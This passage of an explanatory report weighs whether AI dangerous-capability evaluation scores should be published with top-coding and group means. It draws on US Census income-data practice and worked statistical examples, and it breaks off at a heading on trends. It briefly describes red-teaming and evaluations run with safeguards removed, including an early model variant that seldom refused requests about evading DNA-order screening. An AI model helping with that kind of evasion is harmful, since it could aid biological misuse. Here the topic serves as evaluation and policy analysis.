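# Top-coding dangerous-capability evaluation results: protection against misuse and bias in public risk estimates

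## Dangerous-capability tests and the results that get published

Top-coding is a way of publishing data while hiding the largest values. A statistical agency chooses a cut-off, releases every value below it unchanged, and replaces each value above it with either the cut-off or the label "above the cut-off". Some agencies also release the mean of the hidden values so that analysts can still calculate totals and averages. Agencies top-code data to protect people who answer surveys. If a public file of anonymous survey answers included a fortune of $79 billion, readers could make a good guess at its owner and link that person to the other answers in the same record, such as age and household size.

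AI developers and the bodies that test AI models are also somewhat uneasy about publishing high numbers, though for a different reason. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. The public has the most reason to hear about the highest scores, but those may also be the scores that someone planning an attack would most like to see. Top-coding seems to address both concerns by hiding the individual high scores but releasing their average, so that people can still estimate the overall risk.

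No laboratory, institute or research paper appears to have applied top-coding, under that name, to dangerous-capability test results. The case for or against it therefore has to rest on arithmetic, on what happened when agencies top-coded income data, and on the most similar practices evaluators already use.

### Question sets, red-teaming and uplift trials

The quickest kind of test is a benchmark, a fixed list of questions or tasks on which evaluators score every model in the same way. Two of the benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model built for biological research, are typical. For one, OpenAI converted 108 multiple-choice questions about common laboratory protocols into short-answer questions. Each presents a protocol with a serious error and describes the failed result, and the model has to supply the fix. For the other, scientists with PhDs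 wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves and added three troubleshooting questions on each, 156 in all, about hands-on mistakes that people learn about in the lab. The result in both cases is a percentage. Some newer benchmarks consist of long tasks that the model carries out with software tools. A cyber range, which is a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into, is a single, even longer task. The model attempts it several times, and the result is a success rate.

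In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and see what they can get out of the model, instead of using a fixed list. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of one such exercise on GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model of November 2026. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to work with a version of the model that had no biological safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, to try to draw out sensitive information about existing and new biological threats. They concluded that the model was weak at this kind of ideation. Their conclusion is a judgement in words, and an exercise like this may produce no score to mask.

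An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers give one group access to the model and leave a control group with ordinary online resources, set both the same task, and compare success rates. The participants are often novices, and the task is a safe stand-in for part of a real threat, such as a laboratory procedure relevant to engineering a pathogen. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, rates such simulations as the most direct measure of risk that is widely available. They are also slow and expensive. They can overstate the risk, because the organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find alone. They can also understate it, because a small trial can miss an effect that a larger one would have shown. Benchmarks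 cost far less, but the report acknowledges that they often connect only indirectly to real-world harm.

These results all depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often keep versions of a model that rarely refuse requests, because determined users can get around refusals and testing the public version would understate what those users could get the model to do. Published scores therefore often come from a model that ordinary customers cannot use.

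### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models and publish the results in a system card or model report, a long document usually released with the model. Several developers have also published safety frameworks that name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. A capability threshold differs from a top-coding cut-off, though a publisher could set both at the same level.

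Governments also run these tests. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its hardest cyber range, a network with stronger defences than its earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. The institute published a short account on its website and the details in a separate paper.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows unusually clearly the order in which people learn an outside evaluator's results. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, got access to the model on October 26, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered a final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and the public summary followed on December 2. By then, one finding had already led OpenAI to change the model. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an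 early variant refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the safety screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused them all. OpenAI had the exact figures weeks before the summary was published, so masking the published table would have kept them only from others, including researchers, journalists, officials without special access and the public.

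The information those outsiders get already varies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three of the more detailed reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting framework, to establish what developers include and omit about their chemical and biological tests. The reports cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

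### From the verdict down to the transcript

A full report on a model presents results at several levels of detail. The reports on GPT-6.2 Astra include most of these levels.

The broadest published result is an overall risk level. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a passage in which OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for AI self-improvement and for biology and chemistry. A risk level can be informative even without test scores. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the earlier GPT-6 Astra explains the Critical level without giving a cyber test score. It says that, given the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and devise ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

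The model's scores on each evaluation come below the verdict. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biological tests by whether they inform the High or Critical threshold. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory work with viruses, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and well above the expert baseline of 21.6%. On the DNA-screening test, a version without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8%. Developers use such comparisons to argue that a new model is no more dangerous than one already on the market. The scores also let outsiders check the verdict. After reviewing OpenAI's biological results, Mowshowitz doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating in biology, but was not confident of it.

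The next layer breaks a score into tasks or attempts. SecureBio also tested whether the model could rebuild published biological AI tools, and reported scores of 77.9% to 106.6% across tasks, where a score above 100% means that the model outperformed the published baseline. AISI reported that, on its cyber range, both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. A record, the unit that top-coding masks, can thus be a model, a task, a single attempt or, in an uplift trial, a participant, and "the highest values" means something different in each case.

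The details of elicitation and set-up come further down, including the prompts and tools the evaluators used, the safeguards they turned off, and how long they let the model work. Even a list of test names belongs here to a small degree. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) names each biological evaluation in its table of contents, and one of them concerns how coronaviruses enter cells. The transcripts are at the bottom because they record everything the model wrote and did, and the transcript of a successful attack is the part of the report closest to a set of instructions.

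Evaluators already withhold some of the detailed material behind their results. OpenAI has not published its biorisk question set, citing the risk of contamination, since a model that saw the questions in training could score well without the underlying ability. SecureBio's virology questions are also not public. In the red-teaming exercise that Turner describes, OpenAI published the experts' overall verdict but withheld their specific findings, saying these could draw attention to harmful biological ideas. Top-coding would instead make the scores less precise, leaving the verdict unchanged and doing nothing by itself to the prompts or transcripts.

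### Censoring, truncation and redaction

Several ways of withholding results look similar but leave the reader with different information. Suppose a model succeeds in 20%, 35%, 45%, 70% and 90% of its attempts on five tasks, and the publisher sets a cut-off at 50%.

Under censoring, the reader sees 20, 35, 45 and two entries marked "above 50". The reader knows that there are two results above 50, but not how far above. Top-coding is deliberate censoring by the publisher.

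Under truncation, the reader sees only 20, 35 and 45. The high records are missing, and the table doesn't show how many there were. A publisher who suppresses results, or leaves them out entirely, produces a truncated table if the omitted results are those above a cutoff. A note such as "two results withheld" partly fixes this by restoring the count.

With redaction, the publisher reports all five percentages but blacks out the passage on how the model managed the task with the 90% success rate. OpenAI's handling of its red-teaming exercise is closer to redaction than to top-coding, because it withheld the content of the findings.

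### What "unbiased" would mean

Bias is a systematic difference between the estimate readers draw from a published table and the true figure. In the example, the true average is 52%. A reader who takes "above 50" as 50 gets 40%, and a reader of the truncated table gets about 33%. Both estimates are too low, as they would be for any set of scores with values above the cut-off.

Models do not give the same answers every time, so a single run may score too high or too low. Evaluators reduce this random error by repeating the test. SecureBio, for example, put each model through the virology questions at least ten times. Repetition does not reduce the bias that a publisher introduces by masking results afterwards.

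If the publisher also reports that the two hidden results average 80%, the reader can substitute 80% for each and get exactly 52% again, which makes the group mean attractive.

"The true figure" can mean at least three things here, which are easy to confuse: the figure a reader would have calculated from the unmasked table, the model's real ability, or the risk to the public. The unmasked table will understate the model's real ability if the evaluators' elicitation was poor. To estimate public risk from test results, analysts have to combine measured uplift with the number of people who might attempt an attack, how likely they are to try, and their chance of success in real conditions. The Frontier Model Forum calls this extrapolation fundamentally difficult and notes that there is no consensus on how to do it. A group mean can only help readers recover the first figure, and even a perfectly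 reconstructed average is a bad guide to risk if the scores were badly elicited.

### The two claims

The case for top-coding these results depends on two claims, both of which must be true. The first is that masking the upper tail, the highest values in a set of results, hinders misuse. The second is that releasing the group mean in place of the hidden values keeps aggregate statistics, meaning figures computed over many records at once, free of bias. Either claim could be true without the other, because a masked table could support accurate averages without hindering anyone, or it could deny an attacker something useful while misleading everyone else.

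Both claims draw their plausibility from an analogy with surveys, and the analogy is weakest for protection. Statistical agencies top-code to protect anonymous respondents, because an extreme value can reveal who someone is. Analysts lose little, since few of them care which household is the richest. An evaluation report, however, names the model in its title, and its readers want to know what that model did. The evaluator worries about what a reader might do next, so top-coding protects only if knowing the exact score would make that reader more dangerous than knowing the model's name and risk level. Survey agencies never had to consider this question. Their reasoning applies fully only to uplift trials, whose records describe anonymous people. There, top-coding could shield a participant who did conspicuously well, but that would benefit the participant rather than prevent misuse.

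## How top-coding with group means works, and its record in US income data

From 1996 to 2010, the US Census Bureau used group means to top-code incomes in the public file of the Current Population Survey (CPS). The CPS is the source of the official US unemployment figures, and it also collects income data from a large national sample once a year. The 2011 file covered 204,983 people, according to its documentation, *Current Population Survey, 2011 Annual Social and Economic (ASEC) Supplement*. A few economists compared the public file with the underlying incomes, so there is direct evidence of what group means preserved and lost.

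### From raw incomes to a public file

The publisher first chooses which variable to mask. The Census Bureau masks every source of household income separately, such as wages, farm earnings, interest and dividends. If it masked only the total, anyone could recover it by adding up the sources, as Larrimore, Burkhauser and colleagues point out in *Consistent Cell Means for Topcoded Incomes in the Public Use March CPS* (2008). Interviewers asked about 11 sources from 1976 and 24 from 1988.

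Under the guidelines of the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, which vets public releases, the cut-off for each income source should hide the incomes of either 3% of the people who have income from that source or 0.5% of everyone in the file, whichever is fewer people. The board has waived this rule for some sources and allowed a smaller share.

The publisher then sorts the records above the cut-off into groups. For earnings from work, the Census Bureau used twelve groups, defined by sex, whether the person was Black, Hispanic or neither, and whether they worked full-time all year. For each source of unearned income, such as interest or pensions, the Bureau put everyone above the cut-off into one group.

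For each group, the publisher calculates the mean of the true values. The Bureau uses a weighted mean because each CPS record represents many people, and the record's weight is the number of people it represents.

Before releasing the mean, the publisher checks the size of the group. The mean of a single income is that income, and in a group of two, either person could work out the other's. The board requires each mean to be based on at least three records, and often five. The publisher must merge groups that are too small. In 1996, five of the twelve groups for main earnings had too few people above the cut-off, so all five received the same merged mean of about $404,570. The board also blocks a mean that someone could combine with an earlier release to isolate one person's income.

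Finally, the publisher replaces each hidden value with its group's mean and documents the cut-offs, the means and any mergers. The documentation matters because researchers could otherwise apply a mean to the wrong people. Before 1996 the public file showed the same figure for people exactly at the cut-off and people above it. In 1981, wages appeared as $50,000 for 1,003 people, of whom 196 had reported exactly that amount. Calculating the mean only from people above the cut-off and assigning it to all 1,003 would have made the total too high. Larrimore and colleagues therefore included people exactly at the cut-off in their means for those years.

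### Why the total survives

Suppose a group has n records with values x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Its mean is

m = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.

After the substitution, the group consists of n copies of m. Their sum is n × m, which equals the original total, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. The publisher does not change values below the cut-off, so the total and mean of the whole file stay the same. This also works with weights w₁, …, wₙ. The mean is then the sum of each wᵢxᵢ divided by the sum of the weights, so multiplying it by the sum of the weights gives the original weighted total. Neither result depends on the shape of the distribution.

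If five people earn $40,000, $60,000, $80,000, $200,000 and $400,000, their mean income is $156,000. Plain top-coding at a cut-off of $150,000 replaces each of the two highest incomes with $150,000, which lowers the mean to $96,000. Top-coding with the group mean replaces each of them with their average, $300,000, so the mean stays at $156,000.

The result holds only for sums that include all of a group or none of it. If the person earning $200,000 lives in Ohio and the one earning $400,000 lives in Texas, the masked file puts Ohio's total $100,000 too high and Texas's $100,000 too low. If an analyst selects k members of a group with mean m, and their true total is T, the masked file gives k × m, so the error is k × m − T. The error is zero only when the selected members have the same average as the whole group. The twelve groups in the CPS therefore also determined which comparisons would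 be exact, such as men against women, and which would not, such as one state against another. When small groups were merged, some comparisons between the original groups stopped being exact too.

The result also fails for anything other than a simple sum of the values. Suppose a tax takes 40% of income above $350,000. The person earning $400,000 owes $20,000, but in the masked file, where both incomes are $300,000, nobody owes anything. Variance, which measures spread, depends on squared values and always comes out too low unless everyone in the group had the same income. In thousands of dollars, 200² + 400² is 200,000, while two incomes of 300 give 180,000, and the difference of 20,000 comes from the spread within the group.

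### Three ways of masking the same survey

*Income Components*, a guide from IPUMS, which distributes census and survey data to researchers, divides the CPS's history into three phases. In the first, until 1995, the Bureau used plain top-coding. The codebooks for those years did not describe the procedure, so IPUMS treats the maximum values they list as the cut-offs. The wage cut-off was $50,000 in 1976, $75,000 from 1982 and $99,999 from 1985.

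In 1996 the Bureau introduced group means for four kinds of earnings, and in 1999 it extended them to many other sources. It also raised the cut-off for main earnings from $99,999 to $150,000 but lowered the one for wages from a second source, from $99,999 to $25,000. In 1999 it lowered the cut-off for dividends from $99,999 to $15,000, and the number of people above it rose from 52 to 685.

According to Larrimore and colleagues, the Bureau lowered some cut-offs partly so that enough people would be above them to produce meaningful means. A publisher with only a few high values cannot safely release their mean, and the natural way to get a bigger group is to hide more values that would otherwise have been public. By 2007, almost 6% of people in the public file had at least one masked source of income, the highest share since 1976. For several sources, the Bureau was masking more than 5% of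 recipients, although its own guideline required only 3%.

Since 2011 the Bureau has used rank proximity swapping, which exchanges high incomes between people of similar rank.

### How close the group means came

In 2006 the Census Bureau let Larrimore and colleagues use the internal version of the survey. They had to apply through one of the Bureau's secure research centres, swear to keep the data confidential, and submit their results for review before publishing. They received incomes from 1976 to 2005 without the public cut-offs. They then followed the Bureau's procedure, with the same groups and mergers, to calculate the means it would have published if it had used the method since 1976. Their published series runs to 2002, and the Bureau's own means continue from there.

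The table gives mean household income, in dollars, for some of the years that Larrimore and colleagues report. Each year listed is the survey year, and the survey asks about income in the previous year.

| Survey year | Plain top-coding | With group means | Internal file | Shortfall under plain top-coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 15,535 | 15,691 | 15,696 | 1.0% |
| 1985 | 30,723 | 30,725 | 30,725 | less than 0.1% |
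| 1993 | 42,752 | 43,806 | 43,815 | 2.4% |
| 1995 | 45,970 | 48,752 | 48,802 | 5.8% |
| 1996 | 48,409 | 50,697 | 50,704 | 4.5% |
| 2002 | 60,901 | 66,272 | 66,167 | 8.0% |

Plain top-coding caused a large bias that changed from year to year, and group means removed nearly all of it. Household income estimates using group means were within about 0.3% of those from the internal file in every year, and estimates of labour earnings for full-time, year-round workers were closer still. In 1995, mean labour earnings were $34,065 in the internal file, $34,069 with group means and $31,680 without them.

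The household figures probably have slightly larger errors because they are not quite sums over whole groups. Larrimore and colleagues averaged household income over individuals, so the income of an earner with four dependants counts more often than that of an earner who lives alone, and the group means do not account for this.

The near-perfect match in 1985 is less impressive than it looks, because the top incomes were missing from both files. In the 1970s the Bureau's computers stored incomes as five digits, so no recorded wage could exceed $99,999. The Bureau kept some form of cap on the internal file after the storage problem had gone, partly out of concern for privacy and partly because it distrusted very high answers. In 1985 the public cut-off for wages was also $99,999. Group means can only reproduce the data that the publisher has, so "unbiased" here means that the public file matches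 the internal one.

Inequality is a harder test, since group means erase all differences between the people in a group. Larrimore and colleagues plotted the Gini coefficient for each year, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The values from the public file with group means closely follow those from the internal data throughout. With plain top-coding, the values are lower in every year.

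Replacing the hidden incomes with their mean barely changes the Gini because the hidden group is a small part of the population. If the hidden people form a single group at the top, the Gini falls by the product of the group's share of the population, its share of income, and the Gini within the group. Suppose the group is 3% of people with 15% of all income, and the Gini among them is 0.3. The loss is 0.03 × 0.15 × 0.3, or about 0.001. The CPS is more complicated because the Bureau masks each income source separately, but the same reasoning roughly applies. The loss would be much larger in a dataset where the hidden group was a large part of the population.

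This method depends on the publisher calculating the means correctly, and in 2000 the Bureau did not. For men who were neither Black nor Hispanic and worked full-time all year, the public file gave a mean of $229,340 for main earnings above the cut-off. Larrimore and colleagues calculated $300,974 from the internal data. The Bureau's figures made mean household income for the whole country 1.9% too low. The Bureau has acknowledged an error in that year's data, according to IPUMS's *Income Component Cell Means Replacement Values*. Someone with only the public file might have noticed an odd dip but could not have recalculated the mean.

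### False jumps

Switching to group means made each year's figures more accurate but temporarily distorted the trend. Mean household income rose by 10.3% between the 1995 and 1996 surveys in the public files, compared with 3.9% in the internal file. Most of the difference came from the change of method, which restored income that plain top-coding had removed. Measured inequality jumped in the same way. Larrimore and colleagues warn that taking the public series at face value would greatly exaggerate the increase in 1996.

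Economists studying long trends mostly ignored the new means, since using them from 1996 onwards would have created a break in their series. Some dropped the top 2.5% of earners in every year. Others lowered the cut-offs in some years so that the same percentage of people was above them throughout. Many compared only the 90th and 10th percentiles, assuming that top-coding affects people far above the 90th.

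That theory does not fully hold in the CPS, because the Bureau masks each source of income separately rather than the total. In 1990 the cut-off for Social Security income was $29,999. The Bureau masked the benefits of a pensioner who received slightly more than that and had no other income, even though that person was far from the top of the income distribution.

Even when the method stays the same, rising incomes push more people over a fixed cut-off each year, until the agency raises it and the number drops. The number of people with masked main earnings climbed from 523 in 1988 to 1,373 in 1995, then fell to 408 when the cut-off went up in 1996. Under plain top-coding, each of those changes alters the measured mean and measured inequality even if real incomes have not changed. With group means, the overall mean no longer depends on the cut-off, so Larrimore and colleagues urged the Bureau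 to update its cut-offs every year, setting each one as high as confidentiality allowed while leaving enough people above it to form a group.

The internal cap also caused false jumps, which carried over into the series with group means. In 1994 the Bureau raised the internal cap on main earnings from $299,999 to $999,999 and changed how it collected the survey. Mean household income in the internal file rose by 6.6% that year. The series with group means, which follows the internal file more closely than plain top-coding does, rose almost as much. With plain top-coding the rise was only 3.1%, because the public cut-off for earnings had not changed.

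The choice of correction affects conclusions about income inequality. In *Estimating Trends in US Income Inequality Using the Current Population Survey*, Burkhauser, Feng and colleagues (2008) found that the rise in US income inequality slowed significantly after 1993 once they allowed for both the public top-coding and the internal cap. In *Using the Pareto Distribution to Improve Estimates of Topcoded Earnings*, Armour, Burkhauser and Larrimore (2014) argued that earlier attempts to fill in the hidden earnings had systematically underestimated them. They fitted a Pareto distribution, a curve often used for top incomes, to less-censored internal data and used it to build an improved series of group means.

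### Relationships between variables

Many researchers use the CPS and similar surveys to study how income relates to other variables, such as age or spending. Group means protect these studies from error much less well. Everyone in a group is assigned the same income, so if the older members earned more than the younger ones, that pattern is lost.

Crimi and Eddy (2014), in *Top-Coding and Public Use Microdata Samples from the U.S. Census Bureau*, studied how top-coding distorts analyses of the American Community Survey. In that survey, the Census Bureau replaces high incomes with the mean for the state, as IPUMS staff explain in *Does there exist "swap values" for top-coded income variables?*. Crimi and Eddy's main example was the relationship between wages and age. They analyzed every state but presented Alaska and California in detail, because the two differ greatly in population and in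 their distributions of wages and ages. They report that top-coding moved correlations closer to zero.

Replacing wages with group means doesn't always weaken their correlation with age. Averaging removes the link between wages and age within a group, which weakens the correlation, but it also reduces the spread of wages, which strengthens it. If age and wages were unrelated within the group, the correlation would rise slightly. Readers therefore can't correct a correlation from top-coded data by raising it by a standard amount.

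Crimi and Eddy then looked for ways to recover the original values, or at least the original correlations. They considered borrowing information from the Health and Retirement Study, a survey that the Bureau does not run. They report that all their attempts failed and that they saw no other approach likely to work. Researchers can use the group mean to restore a total, but not to determine who in the group had which value.

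An agency that holds the original data can measure how much top-coding distorts a particular analysis. In slides on top-coding, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2018) describes one way to do this, by comparing regression coefficients (measures of how strongly one variable goes with another) from the confidential data with those from the top-coded data. Researchers who have only the public file can't make that comparison, so they don't know how far off their estimates are.

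### Swapping high incomes

Rank proximity swapping deals with some of these losses. The Bureau sorts all incomes at or above the cut-off and swaps values between people whose ranks are close together. It also rounds the values to two significant digits, so $458,321 would become $460,000. The rest of each person's record, including age and occupation, stays the same, as IPUMS staff confirm in *What is swapped when incomes are swapped?*.

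Suppose six people above the cut-off earn $260,000, $310,000, $340,000, $420,000, $700,000 and $950,000, and each swaps incomes with a neighbour on that list. The first person appears with $310,000 and the second with $260,000, and so on up the list. All six incomes are still in the file. With group means, the file would show about $497,000 for all six people.

Swapping therefore keeps the total, the percentiles, the variance and the Gini coefficient for the file as a whole, apart from small errors due to rounding and weights. Subgroup means are no longer exact, because a man's income may have been swapped with a woman's, but the error is limited because the two incomes were similar. IPUMS says the method preserves the distribution above the cut-off while ensuring that no record shows the income its respondent reported, but doesn't say whether this was why the Bureau made the change. Swapping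 also fixes the main weakness that Larrimore and colleagues had identified three years earlier, that group means can't show how incomes vary at the very top. The Bureau also began to update the cut-offs much more often. The one for main earnings rose in steps from $250,000 in 2011 to $458,000 in 2025.

*Data Swapping as a Decision Problem* (Gomatam, Karr and Sanil, 2004) explains that swapping protects people because any record might have been altered, so an intruder who seems to have found someone in the file cannot be certain. Swapping also distorts the relationships between swapped and unswapped variables. Gomatam and colleagues tested this on 48,842 records from the 1993 CPS, swapping values between randomly chosen pairs in 1%, 5% or 10% of records, and distortion grew roughly in proportion to the share of records swapped. Swapping only between people with similar values, as the Bureau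 does with incomes, should cause less distortion than random swapping because each person's value changes little.

The change of method caused new confusion about trends. In *Problems with incwage in 2011*, a query on the IPUMS forum, Vanda reported a huge increase in taxes in 2011 that affected only people at the top. IPUMS attributed the increase to a change in how the tax variable was top-coded, and said that top wages would also be expected to rise that year because of the new swapping procedure.

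In 2012 the Bureau released swapped values for earlier years, back to 1975, so that researchers could use one method throughout, but this did not remove every break in the data. Zhao, in *Yet another question about swap values*, plotted the highest wage in each year and found a large spike in 1994. IPUMS replied by pointing to the limitations described by Larrimore and colleagues, which include the rise in the internal cap that year.

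Swapping hides which record a high value belongs to but leaves the value itself in the table. It therefore suits income data, where the aim is to protect a rich person's identity, but it would not protect dangerous-capability results if the secret is how high the score was.

### Replacing hidden values with simulated ones

An and Little (2007), in *Multiple imputation*, also proposed two alternatives to top-coding that replace high values with plausible invented ones. In multiple imputation, the publisher fits a statistical model to the data and draws a random replacement for each sensitive value, repeating the draw to produce several complete datasets. Analysts run their calculation on each dataset and average the answers. They use the differences between the answers to estimate how much uncertainty the replacement added.

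This last feature is an advantage over a group mean. Standard software will treat a column of identical means as observed values and report more precision than the file can support. Multiple imputation restores variation to the upper tail and lets analysts account for the fact that this variation is simulated. An and Little tested their methods in simulations and illustrated them with data from a 1995 survey of Chinese household incomes. They found that the methods allowed better inferences than top-coded data and still protected respondents well.

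Analysts can also do the imputation themselves after the agency has top-coded the data. *Measuring inequality using censored data* (2011) proposes fitting a flexible curve to the top-coded incomes and drawing the missing values from it. The results depend on how well the curve fits the high incomes, which the analyst can't check because those values are missing. A publisher that does the imputation can fit the model to the real upper tail. Either way, the method needs enough records to fit a believable model.

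### What the good results depended on

The method depended most on having enough records above the cut-off. The CPS had 974 people with main earnings above the cut-off in 2007, enough to fill most of the groups. Where numbers were small, the method worked poorly even in a survey of this size. In 1997 only five people had farm earnings above the cut-off as a secondary source of income, and all of them received the same figure of about $38,800. Means for small groups can also change sharply from year to year. For women who were neither Black nor Hispanic and did not work full-time all year, the mean of main earnings above the cut-off was $576,372 in 1996 and $222,551 in 1997. These women's actual earnings are unlikely to have changed so much in a year, and a few very high incomes probably account for most of the fall.

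Under the Bureau's guidelines, a publisher needs about 167 records with a value for a variable to hide 3% of them and still have five in a group. A publisher with 20 test results would have to hide a quarter of them to reach five.

The respondents' anonymity also mattered. The Bureau could reveal that some Americans earn $400,000 as long as nobody could identify them, and replacing the incomes in a group with their mean was enough to prevent identification.

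Users mostly wanted national averages and broad measures of inequality, which group means preserve exactly or almost exactly. Group means worked badly for users studying correlations or the very top of the distribution, and some of them had to wait for swapped data or apply for access to the internal file. That access also helped everyone else, because without it Larrimore and colleagues could not have extended the means back to 1976 or measured how well they worked, and the public would have had to take the Bureau's averages on trust.

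## What happens to each statistic when evaluation scores are top-coded

Readers of dangerous-capability results are usually less interested in averages than CPS users were. They want to know how capable the best model is, how fast models are improving, or how much harm could follow. Top-coding affects each of these estimates differently, and the effect also depends on what the publisher treats as a record.

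### Attempts, tasks, participants or models

The smallest possible record of an evaluation is a single attempt at a task. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, runs each model six times on every task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When evaluators mark each attempt as a pass or a fail, every success has a value of 1. The mean of the successes is also 1, so replacing them with their mean changes nothing, and top-coding can't hide anything in a table of passes and fails.

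If the publisher averages the attempts on each task, each record becomes a task with a success rate, which can be top-coded. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If success rates above a 50% cut-off were replaced with their mean, that mean would combine tasks the model never fails with tasks it fails fairly often. The average over all tasks would stay exact, but readers would no longer know which tasks the model could do reliably.

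A publisher could top-code the difficulty of the tasks instead of the results. METR has done something close to this, though to check an estimate rather than to hide anything. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. In March, METR (2026) was concerned that it had overestimated the length of its longest tasks, so it reduced every length above eight hours to eight hours and recalculated. The time horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%, while those of older models changed less. Plain top-coding would have the same uneven effect, because only the strongest models' results depend much on the longest tasks.

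In an uplift trial, each record is a participant, and the tables are small. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 participants. Under the Census Bureau's 3% guideline, a publisher would hide four or five of them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports on groups of 47 and 10 novices. Three per cent of 47 is about one person, which is too few for a group mean.

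In a trial, evaluators must also choose whether to pool the two arms when calculating the group mean. Suppose three participants score above the cut-off, two in the AI arm with 84 and 90 and one in the control arm with 66. Their joint mean is 80. Giving all three a score of 80 lowers the AI arm's total by 14 points and raises the control arm's by 14. With 20 people in each arm, the measured uplift shrinks by 1.4 points. Using a separate mean for each arm would keep the uplift exact, but in this example the control arm's mean would reveal one person's score.

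The largest record is a whole model with one overall score. The public usually compares models at this level, and the rest of the calculations here use it.

### Ten invented models

Suppose a developer releases one model each quarter for ten quarters and tests each on the same dangerous-capability benchmark. It then publishes all ten scores at once, top-coded at 60%. Three models score above 60%, and their mean score is 80%.

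| Quarter | True score (%) | Plain top-coding | With the group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 5 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 6 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| 7 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 8 | 66 | 60 | 80 |
| 9 | 78 | 60 | 80 |
| 10 | 96 | 60 | 80 |

The next table gives the statistics a reader would calculate from each column. "Harm" here is the fourth power of the score, for reasons explained below.

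| Statistic | True scores | Plain top-coding | With the group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| Median | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Variance | 663.4 | 293.8 | 617.8 |
| Maximum | 96 | 60 | 80 |
| Share scoring at least 70 | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Share scoring at least 90 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fitted rise per quarter | 8.8 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Mean harm, top three models | 0.470 | 0.130 | 0.410 |

Replacing the scores above the cut-off with group means preserves the overall mean, as it did with incomes. Neither method changes the median, because it lies below the cut-off. For most of the other statistics, group means give results closer to the true values than plain top-coding does, often much closer.

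But few people need the average of these ten scores. Half of the models are more than a year old by the last date in the table, and the average doesn't describe any model that someone could use. Unlike a household survey, where every household counts towards the national picture, a table of AI models may include one model, the newest and strongest, that accounts for most of the risk.

### Spread and the highest score

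The variance falls, as it did with incomes, because replacing the hidden scores with their mean removes the spread among them. The hidden scores of 66, 78 and 96 have a variance of 152 around their mean of 80. They make up 30% of the table, so the table's variance falls by 0.3 × 152 = 45.6, from 663.4 to 617.8.

This loss is only about 7%, but it can affect conclusions about whether a change is real. In *Measuring Labor Earnings Inequality using Public-Use March Current Population Survey Data*, Burkhauser, Feng and Larrimore (2008) found that CPS files with group means understated the variance of earnings for this reason. Jenkins, Burkhauser and colleagues (2009) warned that such files could mislead researchers about differences in inequality. When they used the internal data and allowed for the uncertainty in censored incomes, inequality differed significantly between few pairs of years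 from 1995 to 2004.

The maximum falls much further, from 96 to 80, and three models now share it. The highest score often determines whether a developer needs stronger safeguards.

In this table, the group mean lowers the top score of 96% by 16 points, which is far more than is needed to correct for luck. The highest of several noisy results is often partly due to luck, and METR makes this point about its own longest task lengths, which are probably overestimates. Averaging the top few results reduces the influence of luck, but if the benchmark has 50 independent questions, the standard error of a score of 96% is only about three points.

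### How many models pass a threshold

Suppose a regulator considers a score of at least 90 dangerous and wants to know what share of models reach it. The true share is 10%, but the share calculated from the masked scores is zero. If the regulator instead chooses 70, the true share is 20% and the masked share is 30%, because the model that scored 66 is reported as scoring 80.

Statisticians call these shares exceedance rates. The masked table gives 30% for any threshold between 60 and 80 and zero for any threshold above 80, while the true share falls in steps as the threshold rises past each model's score. Masking can therefore make the situation look worse or better depending on the threshold, and someone who sees only the public table can't tell which has happened.

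A publisher can keep one exceedance rate exact by placing the cut-off at the capability threshold, because everyone can then count the models above it. This works well if everyone agrees on the threshold, but developers and governments have reasons to choose different ones, and a stricter threshold adopted later would have no reliable count.

### The trend

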